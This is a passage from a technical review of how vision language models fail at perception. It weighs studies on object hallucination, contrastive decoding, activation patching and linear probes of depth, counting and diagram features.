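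Faulty reasoning can also cause perceptual errors. Tian and colleagues interrupted Vision-R1-7B at points along its reasoning trace and made it answer immediately. In 32.4% of the cases with a perceptual error, an earlier answer was right. This is a generous estimate of how many errors were recoverable, since one correct answer at any point was enough to count. They also found that the model's attention to the image tokens fell as its trace grew longer. Showing it the image again at intervals raised accuracy by around 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning.

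In the boiler example, the model might read 0.8 bar correctly, write a page about how heating systems work, and then subtract 0.9 instead of 0.8. A shorter trace might prevent this error, but a sharper photograph would not, even though a judge would call the error perceptual and in a sense it is.

### Images that resist description

Both swaps assume that someone can put what the image shows into words. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) dispute this in a position paper, *Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision*. They argue that two pictures with the same description but different geometry can have nearly identical representations after the connecting layer. If the representations are exactly identical, later reasoning cannot tell the pictures apart. They accept that language is adequate for captions and for questions about what an image contains, but they expect trouble with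 tasks such as deciding whether two lines cross, rotating a shape mentally or tracing which regions connect.

Their evidence is the Turing Eye Test, a set of 490 images in four groups: words hidden in detailed scenes, distorted three-dimensional characters, dot patterns like those in colour blindness tests, and invented symbols that fuse several Chinese characters. Fifteen models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o1, scored between 0% and 2.5% on every group. Even with 32 tries per image, no model got more than 5% of any group right. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not show how current models would do.

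Retraining only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised accuracy from 0% to 86.7% on the hidden words and to 94.0% on the distorted characters, while retraining only the language model left both at 0%. This is strong evidence that the failure was perceptual, although the gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style.

It is much weaker evidence that the images resist description, because every answer in the test is a word or a few characters. The hidden word is hard to see, but anyone who sees it can write it down, and a text-only model could then answer immediately. Both swaps would therefore correctly place the error in perception. The retraining result also counts against the argument about the connecting layer, because the information got through when the researchers retrained only the encoder and left the connecting layer and the language model unchanged.

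Mazes are a better test of the objection, and Wang and colleagues discuss them. They reply that a model reasoning step by step in words needs discrete facts, such as "the slope is positive", and that the description has to supply only the facts the question requires. This is convincing for charts and documents, which make up a large part of their training data. It is less convincing for mazes, because the required fact is the route, which the model cannot write down until it has solved the maze. It could list every wall instead, as the correct descriptions in the graph-colouring task list every line, but MoCA penalises descriptions that exceed a length limit. If a model saw every wall correctly but made a mistake in working out the route, its description would probably leave the text-only model with no usable route, and MoCA would record the failure as a seeing error.

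## Object hallucination: failure of vision or pull of language

Researchers disagree about why vision language models wrongly answer yes to questions such as "Is there a sink in the image?", even though these questions need almost no reasoning. Inventing a sink is a perceptual error whatever the cause. Some researchers blame the language model, which has learned that bathrooms usually have sinks and answers accordingly. Others blame the vision encoder, which may produce vectors that don't show clearly what is in the image. The disagreement is rather surprising because both sides have mostly studied the same yes/no benchmark and the same model, LLaVA-1.5 from 2023.

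### How researchers count hallucinated objects

The oldest measure, CHAIR, comes from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). The model writes a caption, and a program compares the objects in it with human annotations of the image. There are two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

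If a caption mentions a dog, a sofa and a lamp, but the image has no lamp, one object in three is invented and the whole caption counts as hallucinated. A model can score well by mentioning very few objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of real objects that the caption mentions.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticised CHAIR as sensitive to the wording of the instruction and biased towards short captions. It introduced POPE, which asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Each of 500 images gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, as *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes. The absent objects come from one of three sources:

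- In the random split, they are any objects that the image lacks.
- In the popular split, they are the most common objects in the dataset.
- In the adversarial split, they are objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image, such as a sink where there is a toilet.

Some early models failed in a very simple way. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to 99.97% of the random questions and so scored 50%.

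*Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the adversarial split as a test of reliance on language priors. But a wrong answer there doesn't prove that a language prior caused it. In *Two Causes, Not One* (2025), Si, Yin and colleagues show LLaVA-1.5 a bathroom with a toilet and no sink. The model finds the toilet but also reports a sink, apparently because it takes part of the toilet as evidence for one. Si and colleagues think it learned this association from training images in which the two appear together. The mistake may well come from the picture, even though it looks like the effect of a language prior.

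POPE's labels also contain errors. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that the error rate differed between splits. The ranking of models changed noticeably with the new labels.

*HallusionBench* (2023) tried to separate the two causes by design, with 1,129 questions about 346 images. According to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), some of the benchmark's questions depend entirely on the image, while others concern things that the model may already know. The benchmark pairs some images with edited versions. For example, if an editor swaps two bars in a chart of well-known population figures, only a model that reads the new chart instead of relying on memory should change its answer. GPT-4V answered 31.42% of the question pairs correctly, and every other model tested scored below 16%, according to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026).

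The pairs are useful for detecting answers that ignore the image, but less useful for explaining them. A model that repeats its old answer after the bars in the chart have moved may have relied on memorized information instead of the chart, or it may have failed to detect the change.

### The case against the language model

To find which component is responsible, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, took the questions from POPE's random split that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and tested its vision encoder on them without the language model. The encoder, CLIP, has a matching text encoder, so one can compare the image with a phrase such as "A photo of a sink" and judge the object present if their vectors are similar enough. CLIP was right on 83.01% of these questions. Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder can detect the objects and that the language model is mainly at fault.

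The other figures in the same table make this much less convincing. Precision, the share of "present" judgments that were right, was 83.71%. Recall, the share of present objects that CLIP found, was 98.33%. Let *s* be the share of these questions in which the object really is in the image. CLIP's errors are the present objects it missed plus the absent ones it judged present, so

$$0.1699 = (1-0.9833)\,s + 0.9833\,s\left(\frac{1}{0.8371}-1\right)$$

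which gives *s* ≈ 0.817. Out of every 100 questions that LLaVA-1.5 got wrong, CLIP's judgments must therefore have been roughly as follows:

| | CLIP judged present | CLIP judged absent |
|---|---|---|
| Object in the image | 80.3 | 1.4 |
| Object not in the image | 15.6 | 2.7 |

CLIP scored 83.0%, only slightly more than the 81.7% that always answering "present" would have scored. It also rejected only about 15% of the absent objects. The result therefore provides almost no support for the claim that the encoder correctly registers an object's absence when LLaVA-1.5 hallucinates it.

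This calculation assumes that "present" is the positive class. The accuracy and F1 scores that Ren and colleagues report for LLaVA-1.5 on the same split support that assumption, since they imply that 81% of its errors there were missed objects.

CLIP's 98% recall on the missed objects is weak evidence that the encoder had detected them, because CLIP also classified about 85% of the absent objects as present. This high false positive rate may be partly due to the similarity cut-off. The absent objects may also have been unusually hard, since LLaVA-1.5 had already hallucinated them. AUROC would measure how well the similarities separate present objects from absent ones across all cut-offs.

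Ren and colleagues' second experiment compared LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities with those its language model produced from the text of the question alone. The two were closer when LLaVA-1.5 was wrong (average KL divergence 0.46) than when it was right (1.20), as one would expect if a language prior had caused the errors.

However, we would expect the same pattern if vision had failed, because a model that gets little useful information from an image has to rely on the words. Plain uncertainty could also produce the pattern. Suppose the language model, given only the question, assigns 50% each to yes and no. An answer with 95% confidence then diverges from the text-only answer by 0.71 bits, and one with 70% confidence diverges by 0.12 bits. If wrong answers tend to be less confident, they will be closer to the text-only distribution even if the language prior is no stronger.

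### The case against the vision encoder

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, argue that many hallucinations begin in the image representation. They asked LLaVA-1.5 ten yes/no questions about each image, then took 500 images on which it had answered every question correctly and 500 on which it had made at least one mistake. They measured the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, between each image's vector and the vector for a correct caption. The average was 0.158 for the images with no mistakes and −0.122 for the others.

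The difference is large, but cluttered images could explain some of it. The model has more chances to make a mistake with a photograph of a crowded kitchen than with one of a single dog, and a one-sentence caption is also likely to describe the kitchen less well.

They also mapped which parts of the image most affected the model's answer. When the object was present, the maps for wrong answers were more spread out than those for right ones, with 5.1% higher entropy. When it was absent, the maps for wrong answers were more concentrated, with 6.2% lower entropy, as if the model had relied on something that resembled the object. But the method traces influence backwards from the final answer, so the language model also affects the maps. If the language model already favours a sink as the answer, it could cause the same concentration by giving extra weight to anything sink-like.

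Their best evidence comes from changing the visual input or the encoder itself and measuring POPE accuracy, averaged over the three splits:

| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.842 |
| Noise added to the image | 0.739 |
| Image reduced to 112 × 112 pixels | 0.751 |
| Weaker vision encoder | 0.822 |
| Stronger vision encoder | 0.864 |

These results show that better visual information reduces errors. The three harmful changes are weak evidence about why the unmodified model fails, since damaging any part that a system needs will make it worse. The stronger encoder is more informative because it removes errors that the model was actually making. It reduced the error rate from 15.8% to 13.6%, eliminating about one error in seven. The remaining errors could come from the language model or from images that are still too hard for the stronger encoder.

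Xu and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of nearly identical images. The model answers correctly on one image in each pair and wrongly on the other, which has tiny pixel changes chosen to cause the error. This training raised accuracy to 0.881. When they replaced the altered images with false captions written by GPT-5.5, accuracy reached only 0.849. They take this as evidence that the underlying problem is visual. But the training adjusted the vision encoder, the connecting layer and the language model together, so the improvement could have come from any of them.

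### The same model making opposite mistakes

LLaVA-1.5 makes quite different mistakes in different studies. Since half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, one can work out the number of missed and invented objects from the published scores. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, also give counts for LLaVA-1.5. The table shows errors per 100 questions on images from the MS COCO collection:

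| Study | Model | Split | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Ren and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| Bendre and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | All three | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Random | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Xu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adversarial | 4.5 | 17.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 mostly misses objects in Ren and colleagues' experiments and mostly invents them in Xu and colleagues'. The two groups are therefore largely explaining different errors, even though they use the same name.

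The difference probably comes from how they ran the model, for example how they worded the question. When Ren and colleagues adopted the setup of an earlier study, which asked whether an object was "present in the image", LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the adversarial split was 58.1% instead of 79.0%. Other settings may have changed too, but the model's tendency to answer yes is evidently easy to shift.

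Si and colleagues argue that missed and invented objects have different causes. One of their photographs shows a person holding a spoon, but LLaVA-1.5 answers that there is no spoon. Its attention falls on the right place, so they infer that it detected the spoon, but with too little confidence to report it. They attribute invented objects to false associations, such as the one between the toilet and the sink.

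They tested this by changing the model's attention. Increasing attention to the areas it already favoured made it more likely to answer yes, and increasing attention to other areas made it more likely to answer no, whether or not the object was there. This shows that the model uses those areas as evidence, but not that it had recognised the spoon, because it could attend to the right place and still see only an unidentifiable grey smudge.

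If Si and colleagues are right, neither side's explanation covers both missed and invented objects. Models would fail to report some objects that the encoder had picked up, and would invent some objects because of misread visual features. Overall POPE accuracy can't test this, because it combines the two kinds of error.

### What contrastive decoding turned out to do

Contrastive decoding is a family of methods for reducing hallucinations without retraining the model. If it worked as its inventors intended, it would be good evidence that language priors cause hallucinations. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with an altered input that is supposed to bring out its language prior. The method then adjusts the score *z* of each possible next word:

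$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{normal}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{normal}} - z_{\text{altered}})$$

*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) uses a noisy copy of the image as the altered input. Ren and colleagues remove the image altogether and increase α when the two sets of scores are similar. Both methods should lower the probability of words that the model scores highly when the image is noisy or missing.

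Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found a simpler explanation for the gains of visual contrastive decoding on POPE, which is that the method makes the model answer yes more often. LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to only 39.2% of the random COCO questions, although yes was correct for half of them. The method raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from another collection, the model already answered yes too often, at 54.0%. The method raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

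The noisy image made the model answer "no" more often rather than bringing out hallucinated objects, so subtracting its scores pushed the model towards "yes". Instructing the model to answer "yes" if possible produced gains similar to those of the contrastive methods.

Bendre and colleagues examined the individual questions to which LLaVA-1.5 had answered yes. When the object is absent, a useful correction should push against the yes, but visual contrastive decoding pushed further towards it for 96.5% of these invented objects. The size of its push separated invented objects from real ones with an AUROC of 0.523, barely better than chance. Adding the same fixed amount to the score for yes on every question gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for ordinary greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable word). This beat all three contrastive methods they tested, even though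 a fixed amount contains no information about any image. A probe could detect from the middle layers whether the object was present, so the information was available.

The choice of baseline explains much of the rest. The original results for visual contrastive decoding come from sampling words at random according to their probabilities. Contrastive methods also exclude improbable words, which makes sampling behave more like greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues compared the percentage of captions with an invented object, CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, under each approach:

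| Model | Sampling | Visual contrastive decoding | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. The same issue affects *NoLan*, whose method raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy on the COCO questions from 81.37% with sampling to 85.52%, almost exactly what Bendre and colleagues got from greedy decoding alone. The published gain is therefore weak evidence that removing a language prior helped, though the method might do better with greedy decoding, since Ren and colleagues also sampled from their adjusted scores.

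Language priors may still cause hallucinations, since a method can fail to remove priors that are present. But the improved scores are not evidence that they do.

### Tracing the error inside five models

Another approach is to look for the parts of the network that produce the wrong answer. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, did this with activation patching, which involves running the model three times on each question:

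1. In the clean run, the model sees the real image, and the researchers save the output of every component. Each layer has two components, one that moves information between positions and one that processes each position separately.
2. In the corrupted run, they add so much noise to the image tokens that accuracy falls to about 50%.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one component's output from the clean run.

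Liu, Zhong and colleagues measured a component's effect as how much restoring it raises the score of the right answer relative to the wrong one. They used 1,000 adversarial POPE questions for each of five models. They assigned components to a "grounding pathway" if their effects were clearly larger when the model answered correctly, and to a "hallucination pathway" if their effects were clearly larger when it hallucinated.

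In every model, the grounding components on average supported the true answer when the model was right and the hallucinated answer when it was wrong. Liu, Zhong and colleagues infer that a language bias has taken over these components. However, patching was likely to produce this reversal anyway, because restoring an important component tends to move the model back towards its clean-run answer, which was wrong in the cases where it hallucinated.

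The result may even slightly favour the visual explanation. Only the image tokens differ between the clean and corrupted runs, so everything the patch restores depends on the image. If the patch makes the model more likely to report a sink that isn't there, something in the picture helped to suggest the sink. It could have been a shape the model misread, or a toilet it recognised correctly and associates with sinks.

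Liu, Zhong and colleagues then weakened the hallucination pathway by multiplying its components' outputs by 0.25 or 0.5. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the share of absent objects that the model reported fell from 18.4% to 4.4%, a reduction of 76%, while accuracy hardly changed. The reductions in the other four models ranged from 40% to 64%.

Unchanged accuracy is a warning sign here, because if a model invents far fewer objects and is right no more often, it must be missing more. Assuming that half the test questions concern objects that are present, as in POPE as a whole, the published figures imply the following error rates:

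| Model | Absent objects invented (%) | Present objects missed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 8.5 → 15.4 |

Weakening the pathway therefore seems mostly to make the models more likely to answer no, much as visual contrastive decoding makes LLaVA-1.5 more likely to answer yes. Weakening the same number of randomly chosen components did not reduce hallucination, so the pathway does have a particular role, but the experiment doesn't show that this role is to carry a language prior.

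Some evidence suggests a more specific effect. On AMBER, another benchmark, weakening the pathway reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36% to 47% in three of the five models, but had little or no effect on false claims about attributes in three of the five. The right answer to every AMBER question in the test was no, so a general tendency to say no would reduce false claims. That tendency should also reduce false claims about attributes, though, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

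### Object size, long answers and newer models

Weak visual evidence and the pull of language can both affect a model's judgment of the same object. In *Watch Closely*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2025) made three images in which a car became progressively smaller while a person stayed the same size. The model's score for the word "car" fell almost in proportion to the car's area, while its score for "person" barely changed. They then changed the opening of the prompt from "In this picture" to "On the road", and the score for "car" rose sharply, even with a blank image. This is only one example, but it suggests that as an object gets smaller, the visual evidence weakens and language has more influence on the answer.

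Answer length probably matters too. Xu and colleagues argue that one-word answers depend mainly on the image, while a long caption gives the model more of its own text to continue. Their training on altered images reduced errors on POPE by about a quarter, but the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object fell only from 50.8% to 49.4%. They attribute the smaller gain to the stronger influence of language in long text. But the training used short answers, so it may just have transferred poorly to captions. Length also cannot explain the disagreement with Ren and colleagues, since both groups tested LLaVA-1.5 on yes/no questions.

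Much of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5, and not all newer models make the same mistakes. On Xu and colleagues' adversarial questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 11.1 objects per 100 questions and invented 2.5, while InternVL-3.5-4B missed 4.8 and invented 8.9. An explanation of invented objects would therefore cover most of InternVL's errors but few of Qwen's. Both models also answered every question correctly on the object-existence part of MME, another yes/no benchmark, so we can no longer learn much about them from some of the older tests.

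The experiments carry over to newer models to different degrees. Bendre and colleagues confirmed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B that greedy decoding beats contrastive decoding for captions, but they ran their layer-by-layer analysis only on LLaVA-1.5. Liu, Zhong and colleagues included Qwen3-VL-8B in their experiments. Ren and colleagues' encoder test would be harder to repeat on that model because it requires a text encoder that matches the vision encoder, and Qwen3-VL's joint training may have undone any such match.

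An experiment could settle the dispute for a newer model by using greedy decoding and a single wording of the question, and by varying object size and answer length separately. It would need to count missed and invented objects separately, and any test of the encoder would need a cut-off chosen on other images. If the encoder separated present from absent objects well on the questions the model got wrong, the fault would lie in the later stages. If it did not, suppressing the language prior could not supply the missing information.

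## What the image representation contains and what the answer uses

When a model misreads a gauge needle as 1.0 bar, its answer doesn't show whether the vision encoder captured the needle's true position. To find out, researchers train probes at successive points between the image and the answer, and look for the point where the correct reading stops being recoverable. There are three possible outcomes:

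| Outcome | Probe at the encoder output | Probe in later layers | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encoded | Fails | Fails | Wrong |
| Encoded but lost on the way | Succeeds | Fails | Wrong |
| Available but overridden | Succeeds | Succeeds | Wrong |

A better encoder could add information that the image representation lacks, but it wouldn't make the model use information that is already there. A probe can miss information that is present in the representation, and it can also detect information that the model doesn't use, so neither result is conclusive without further evidence.

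### Following depth through the network

Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera. To test whether Qwen3-VL-8B's internal states contain the answer, they average the vectors of the image tokens that cover each object, which gives one vector *c* per object. They then train a linear probe on the rescaled difference between the two:

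$$P(\text{A is closer}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (c_A - c_B) + b\big)$$

Training chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability.

The probe's accuracy was 74.0% just before the connecting layer and 99.7% just after it, and it stayed near that level through the language model. In Gemma-4-12B, accuracy was 62.5% before the connecting layer and 66.0% after it, and approached 100% only after the first language-model layer.

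The connecting layer in Qwen3-VL-8B receives only the encoder's output, so the information about depth must already have been there, in a form that the linear probe mostly missed. A low probe score at the encoder output therefore doesn't prove that the output lacks a feature.

It is also hard to establish whether information is lost along the way. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) trained probes to read the exact depth of objects in computer-generated scenes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes explained 61% of the variation in depth at the output of the connecting layer and 89% at layer 28 of the language model. Dan links the lower figure to a loss of spatial information that another study found at the connecting layer of a similar-sized model. If so, the loss was not permanent. Depth information may have reached the language model through DeepStack's extra connections, or survived the connecting layer in a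 form that was hard to read.

The model can also change how it represents a fact. Zou and Marttinen trained two probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model prepares its answer. One predicted which object was closer and did little better than chance on the rendered scenes. The other predicted the correct option letter, A or B, and reached 91.3%. The model had apparently converted depth into a letter by then, so using only the first probe could have led to the mistaken conclusion that depth was lost before the answer.

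### Features that encoders leave out

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that encoders omit features. It looked for pairs of visibly different images that CLIP, the encoder in many models at the time, represented as nearly identical. Models, including GPT-4V, did badly on simple questions about the differences. This suggests that some of the failures began in the encoder, though nearly identical vectors can still differ in ways that a language model could learn to use.

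In the newer Turing Eye Test, retraining the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B taught the model to read the hidden words, but retraining its language model did not. The original encoder had evidently not passed the words on in a usable form.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, found that the main bottleneck was the language model's use of the visual information. It compared full models with direct readouts from their vision encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The full models did much worse than their encoders and were often close to chance. These results are compatible, since an encoder can represent depth well and hidden words badly.

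Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, 2026) looked for this gap in diagrams. They drew graphs of five labelled nodes joined by arrows and asked about 11 properties, such as the colour of node A or the direction of the arrow between A and B. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, and they repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. For each property, they trained linear probes on the hidden states at every layer of the encoder and the language model.

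One of the researchers' first probes, trained to identify the colour of node A, reached 100% accuracy at some positions by outputting whatever colour was in that patch, whether or not the patch belonged to node A. To prevent this, the researchers added training diagrams without node A, for which the correct output was "absent". They also tested the probes on node layouts not used in training.

They then checked whether the model used what the probes had found. They replaced the hidden states at every position where the probe beat chance with an average state, and compared the effect with replacing the same number of states at random positions. The last column below shows the difference for the final encoder layer that they tested, in percentage points:

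| Property | Chance (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy (%) | Effect of replacing the probed positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a node | 20.0 | 78.4 | −55.7 |
| Number of arrows into a node | 20.0 | 53.7 | −17.5 |
| Colour of an edge | 12.5 | 80.6 | −32.9 |
| Whether an edge exists | 50.0 | 81.2 | +0.1 |
| Direction of an edge | 50.0 | 53.9 | −0.6 |

For node shape, this is strong evidence that the answer depends on the positions the probe identified. The model also usually identified correctly whether an edge existed, but replacing the probed positions did no more harm than replacing random ones, so the probe had apparently missed what the model was using. This makes sense because each probe reads one position, while evidence of an edge may be spread over many.

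Yoshida and colleagues emphasise the direction of edges and the existence of two-step paths. The model's answers were close to chance on both, but probes could decode both from its hidden states. Yoshida and colleagues therefore conclude that the model may have the relevant signals but fail to use them.

The evidence for this is thin. A probe counts as successful if it beats chance at all, and the score for each layer of image positions is the accuracy at the best position. For a yes/no property, each test set has 200 diagrams, so a probe that guesses at random would typically land within about 3.5 points of 50%. The best of 100 independent guessing probes would average around 59%. Picking the best position probably inflates the real scores by less than this, because neighbouring positions are not independent and a probe that sometimes outputs "absent" will score lower. Even so, a score slightly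 above 50% is weak evidence that the layer contains the property.

The replacement test can't help here either, because a model that already answers at chance has no accuracy to lose. These results therefore don't show whether the model ignores a good representation of edge direction or has only a poor one.

### Counting the legs of an altered ostrich

*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses pictures that contradict a familiar count. For example, the model must say how many legs an ostrich has in a picture edited to give it a third. Across 197 pairs of ordinary and altered images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly on 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the altered ones, where it usually gave the familiar answer.

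They trained a small nonlinear probe at each language-model layer to read a count from 1 to 9 at the last position of the prompt. The training images were ordinary counting photographs that the model had answered correctly, so the probes couldn't have learned that altered images have unusual counts. They then applied the probes to altered images on which the model had given the familiar, wrong answer, using only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on held-out photographs. In 49.8% of these cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probe at some intermediate layer assigned more than half its probability to the true count. Later layers then favoured the familiar count.

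In these cases, the true count appears to have been overridden. In the remaining 50.2% and 37.5%, the true count may never have reached the last position, or the probe may have failed to detect it. The first group may also be slightly too large, because the true count could pass the threshold at any of several layers. It would help to know how often a third count, neither true nor familiar, passes the same test.

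Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the internal states affected the answer, in Qwen2.5-VL-3B only. They ran the model on the ordinary ostrich but replaced the hidden state at the last position with the one from the altered ostrich. Swapping the state in middle layers barely changed the answer. Swapping it just before layer 27 raised the score for the true count relative to the familiar one by 0.067. The increase was 0.227 when the swap came after that layer's attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and 0.301 when it came at the end of the network.

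The swap changes only the last position, so later layers that draw on the image tokens still get information from the ordinary image. The jump at layer 27 therefore shows that the last position collects evidence about the count from other positions at that layer. Some of the evidence that the probes could read earlier may have had little influence on the answer, so a count that probes can read isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

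By the last layer, the swap reproduces the altered image's full effect on the answer. That effect is a score difference of 0.301, which multiplies the odds of "three" over "two" by only about 1.35. The third leg affected the model's output, but rarely by enough to change its answer.

The encoder seems to have captured some of these counts. When Zhou and colleagues trained the language model in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on such image pairs without changing the encoder, accuracy rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. This is the opposite of the result for hidden words. However, the training and test images came from the same collection, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

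*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) also found that models had captured visual information even when their answers followed a language prior. On questions about colour, the final layer of InternVL2-8B scored the colour shown in the image above the colour expected from the language prior in 58% of cases, compared with 87% for the larger 26B version.

### When a misleading cue wins

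The clearest overridden readings come from the depth experiments. In ordinary photographs, nearer objects tend to be lower in the frame and look larger. Zou and Marttinen rendered scenes in which one of these cues points to the wrong object. When height in the frame was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly only 42.8% of the time, but the readout from its image tokens was right 99.0% of the time. So for at least 98% of the model's errors, the correct order was readable from the image tokens.

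To rule out a probe that merely exploits other clues, the researchers trained it on scenes where neither size nor height predicted depth. They also replaced the image while keeping the question and the object positions fixed. On the height conflicts, the readout's accuracy then fell from 99% to 63% with a grey image and 49% with a mismatched one. On real photographs, the readout worked just as well for combinations of object types that the probe had not seen in training.

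To test whether the answer depends on this information, they strengthened it. The edit pushes the image tokens of the two objects in opposite directions along the probe's axis, according to which object the readout already favours, so it needs no knowledge of the right answer. The table shows accuracy on scenes where height is misleading, before and after the edit:

| Model | Rendered scenes (%) | Photographs (%) |
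|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 75.0 → 80.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 46.5 → 61.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 63.2 → 63.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 39.6 → 38.2 |

In Qwen3-VL-8B, pushing in a random direction did nothing useful, and reversing the push moved answers the other way, so the answer responds to depth information specifically. But the push was very large. In the rendered scenes, it moved each object's tokens by the average length of a token vector. The result shows that depth can override the misleading cue when amplified, but it is weaker evidence of how much depth influences the answer at its normal strength.

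Gemma-4-12B is an exception. Its readout was also right on 99% of the rendered height conflicts at one layer, but the edit, made at an earlier layer, raised its accuracy by only 3.6 points. Either Gemma barely uses this axis when it answers, or it uses the information in a way that a simple push along the axis doesn't affect. Depth was about equally readable in Gemma and Qwen3-VL-8B, so readability alone could not have predicted the difference in the edit's effect.

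### Does "decodable" mean that the model knew?

A probe is trained on the right answers, and the model may never have learned to do what the probe does. One standard precaution is a control task, such as training the same probe on shuffled labels to see how well it does when there is nothing to find. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, show why this isn't enough. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's point of view, and compared probe accuracy with the model's accuracy on the real image and on a grey rectangle. All figures are percentages:

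| Direction | Probe | Probe with shuffled labels | Answers, real image | Answers, grey image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 84.9 | 57 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above or below | 94.1 | 63 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front or back | 77.2 | 55 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

The probe distinguishes above from below extremely well, but the model does badly. Amplifying the relevant signal raises the model's accuracy from 59% to 79%, though not by helping it use visual information from the picture. The model does equally well without the picture, and the amplification helps almost as much with a grey image (19 points) as with the real one (21 points). Liao and colleagues found the same broad pattern in 13 of the 14 models they tested. The exception, SmolVLM-2.2B, was near chance even on left and right.

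They explain the probe's 94.1% as a readable default towards "above". A default can't fully explain the result, because "above" was correct for only about 31% of the questions and a fixed preference is the same for every question. The probe may have picked up hints from the object names. A lamp is usually above a table, for example, and even with the grey image the model averaged about 70% across the two classes, where chance is 50%. Or the hidden states may contain visual information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Running the probe itself on grey images, as Zou and Marttinen did, would distinguish these two explanations.

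For front and back, the model was less accurate with the picture than without it, so it evidently used something in the image, but in a way that led it to the wrong answer. It still scored below chance when asked instead which object was closer or farther. Yet the same model judged depth correctly on two other benchmarks, so Liao and colleagues suspect a conflict over what the directions mean from the camera's viewpoint. If they are right, the model can see depth but misapplies the spatial terms.

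Dan's *CueClash* instead compares the probe with a reader that has no access to the model. Its 3D scenes of coloured blocks, spheres, cylinders and cones are paired with statements such as "the pink cube would fit between the purple cylinder and the orange sphere". For half of the statements, comparing sizes or positions in the flat picture gives the wrong answer. A probe on Qwen3-VL-4B's image tokens recovered each object's position on the ground, and Dan used those positions to work out whether the statements were true. This gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 61.8% for the model's own answers. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 70.8% and 63.3%.

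The same kind of probe reached 87.8% when applied to exact pixel measurements of the objects instead of hidden states, so the probe can do much of the conversion from picture to layout. Its accuracy on hidden states therefore doesn't show that the models have worked out the layout and fail to report it. Dan concludes only that the picture's information reaches the language model, not that the model has formed a better layout than the picture provides.

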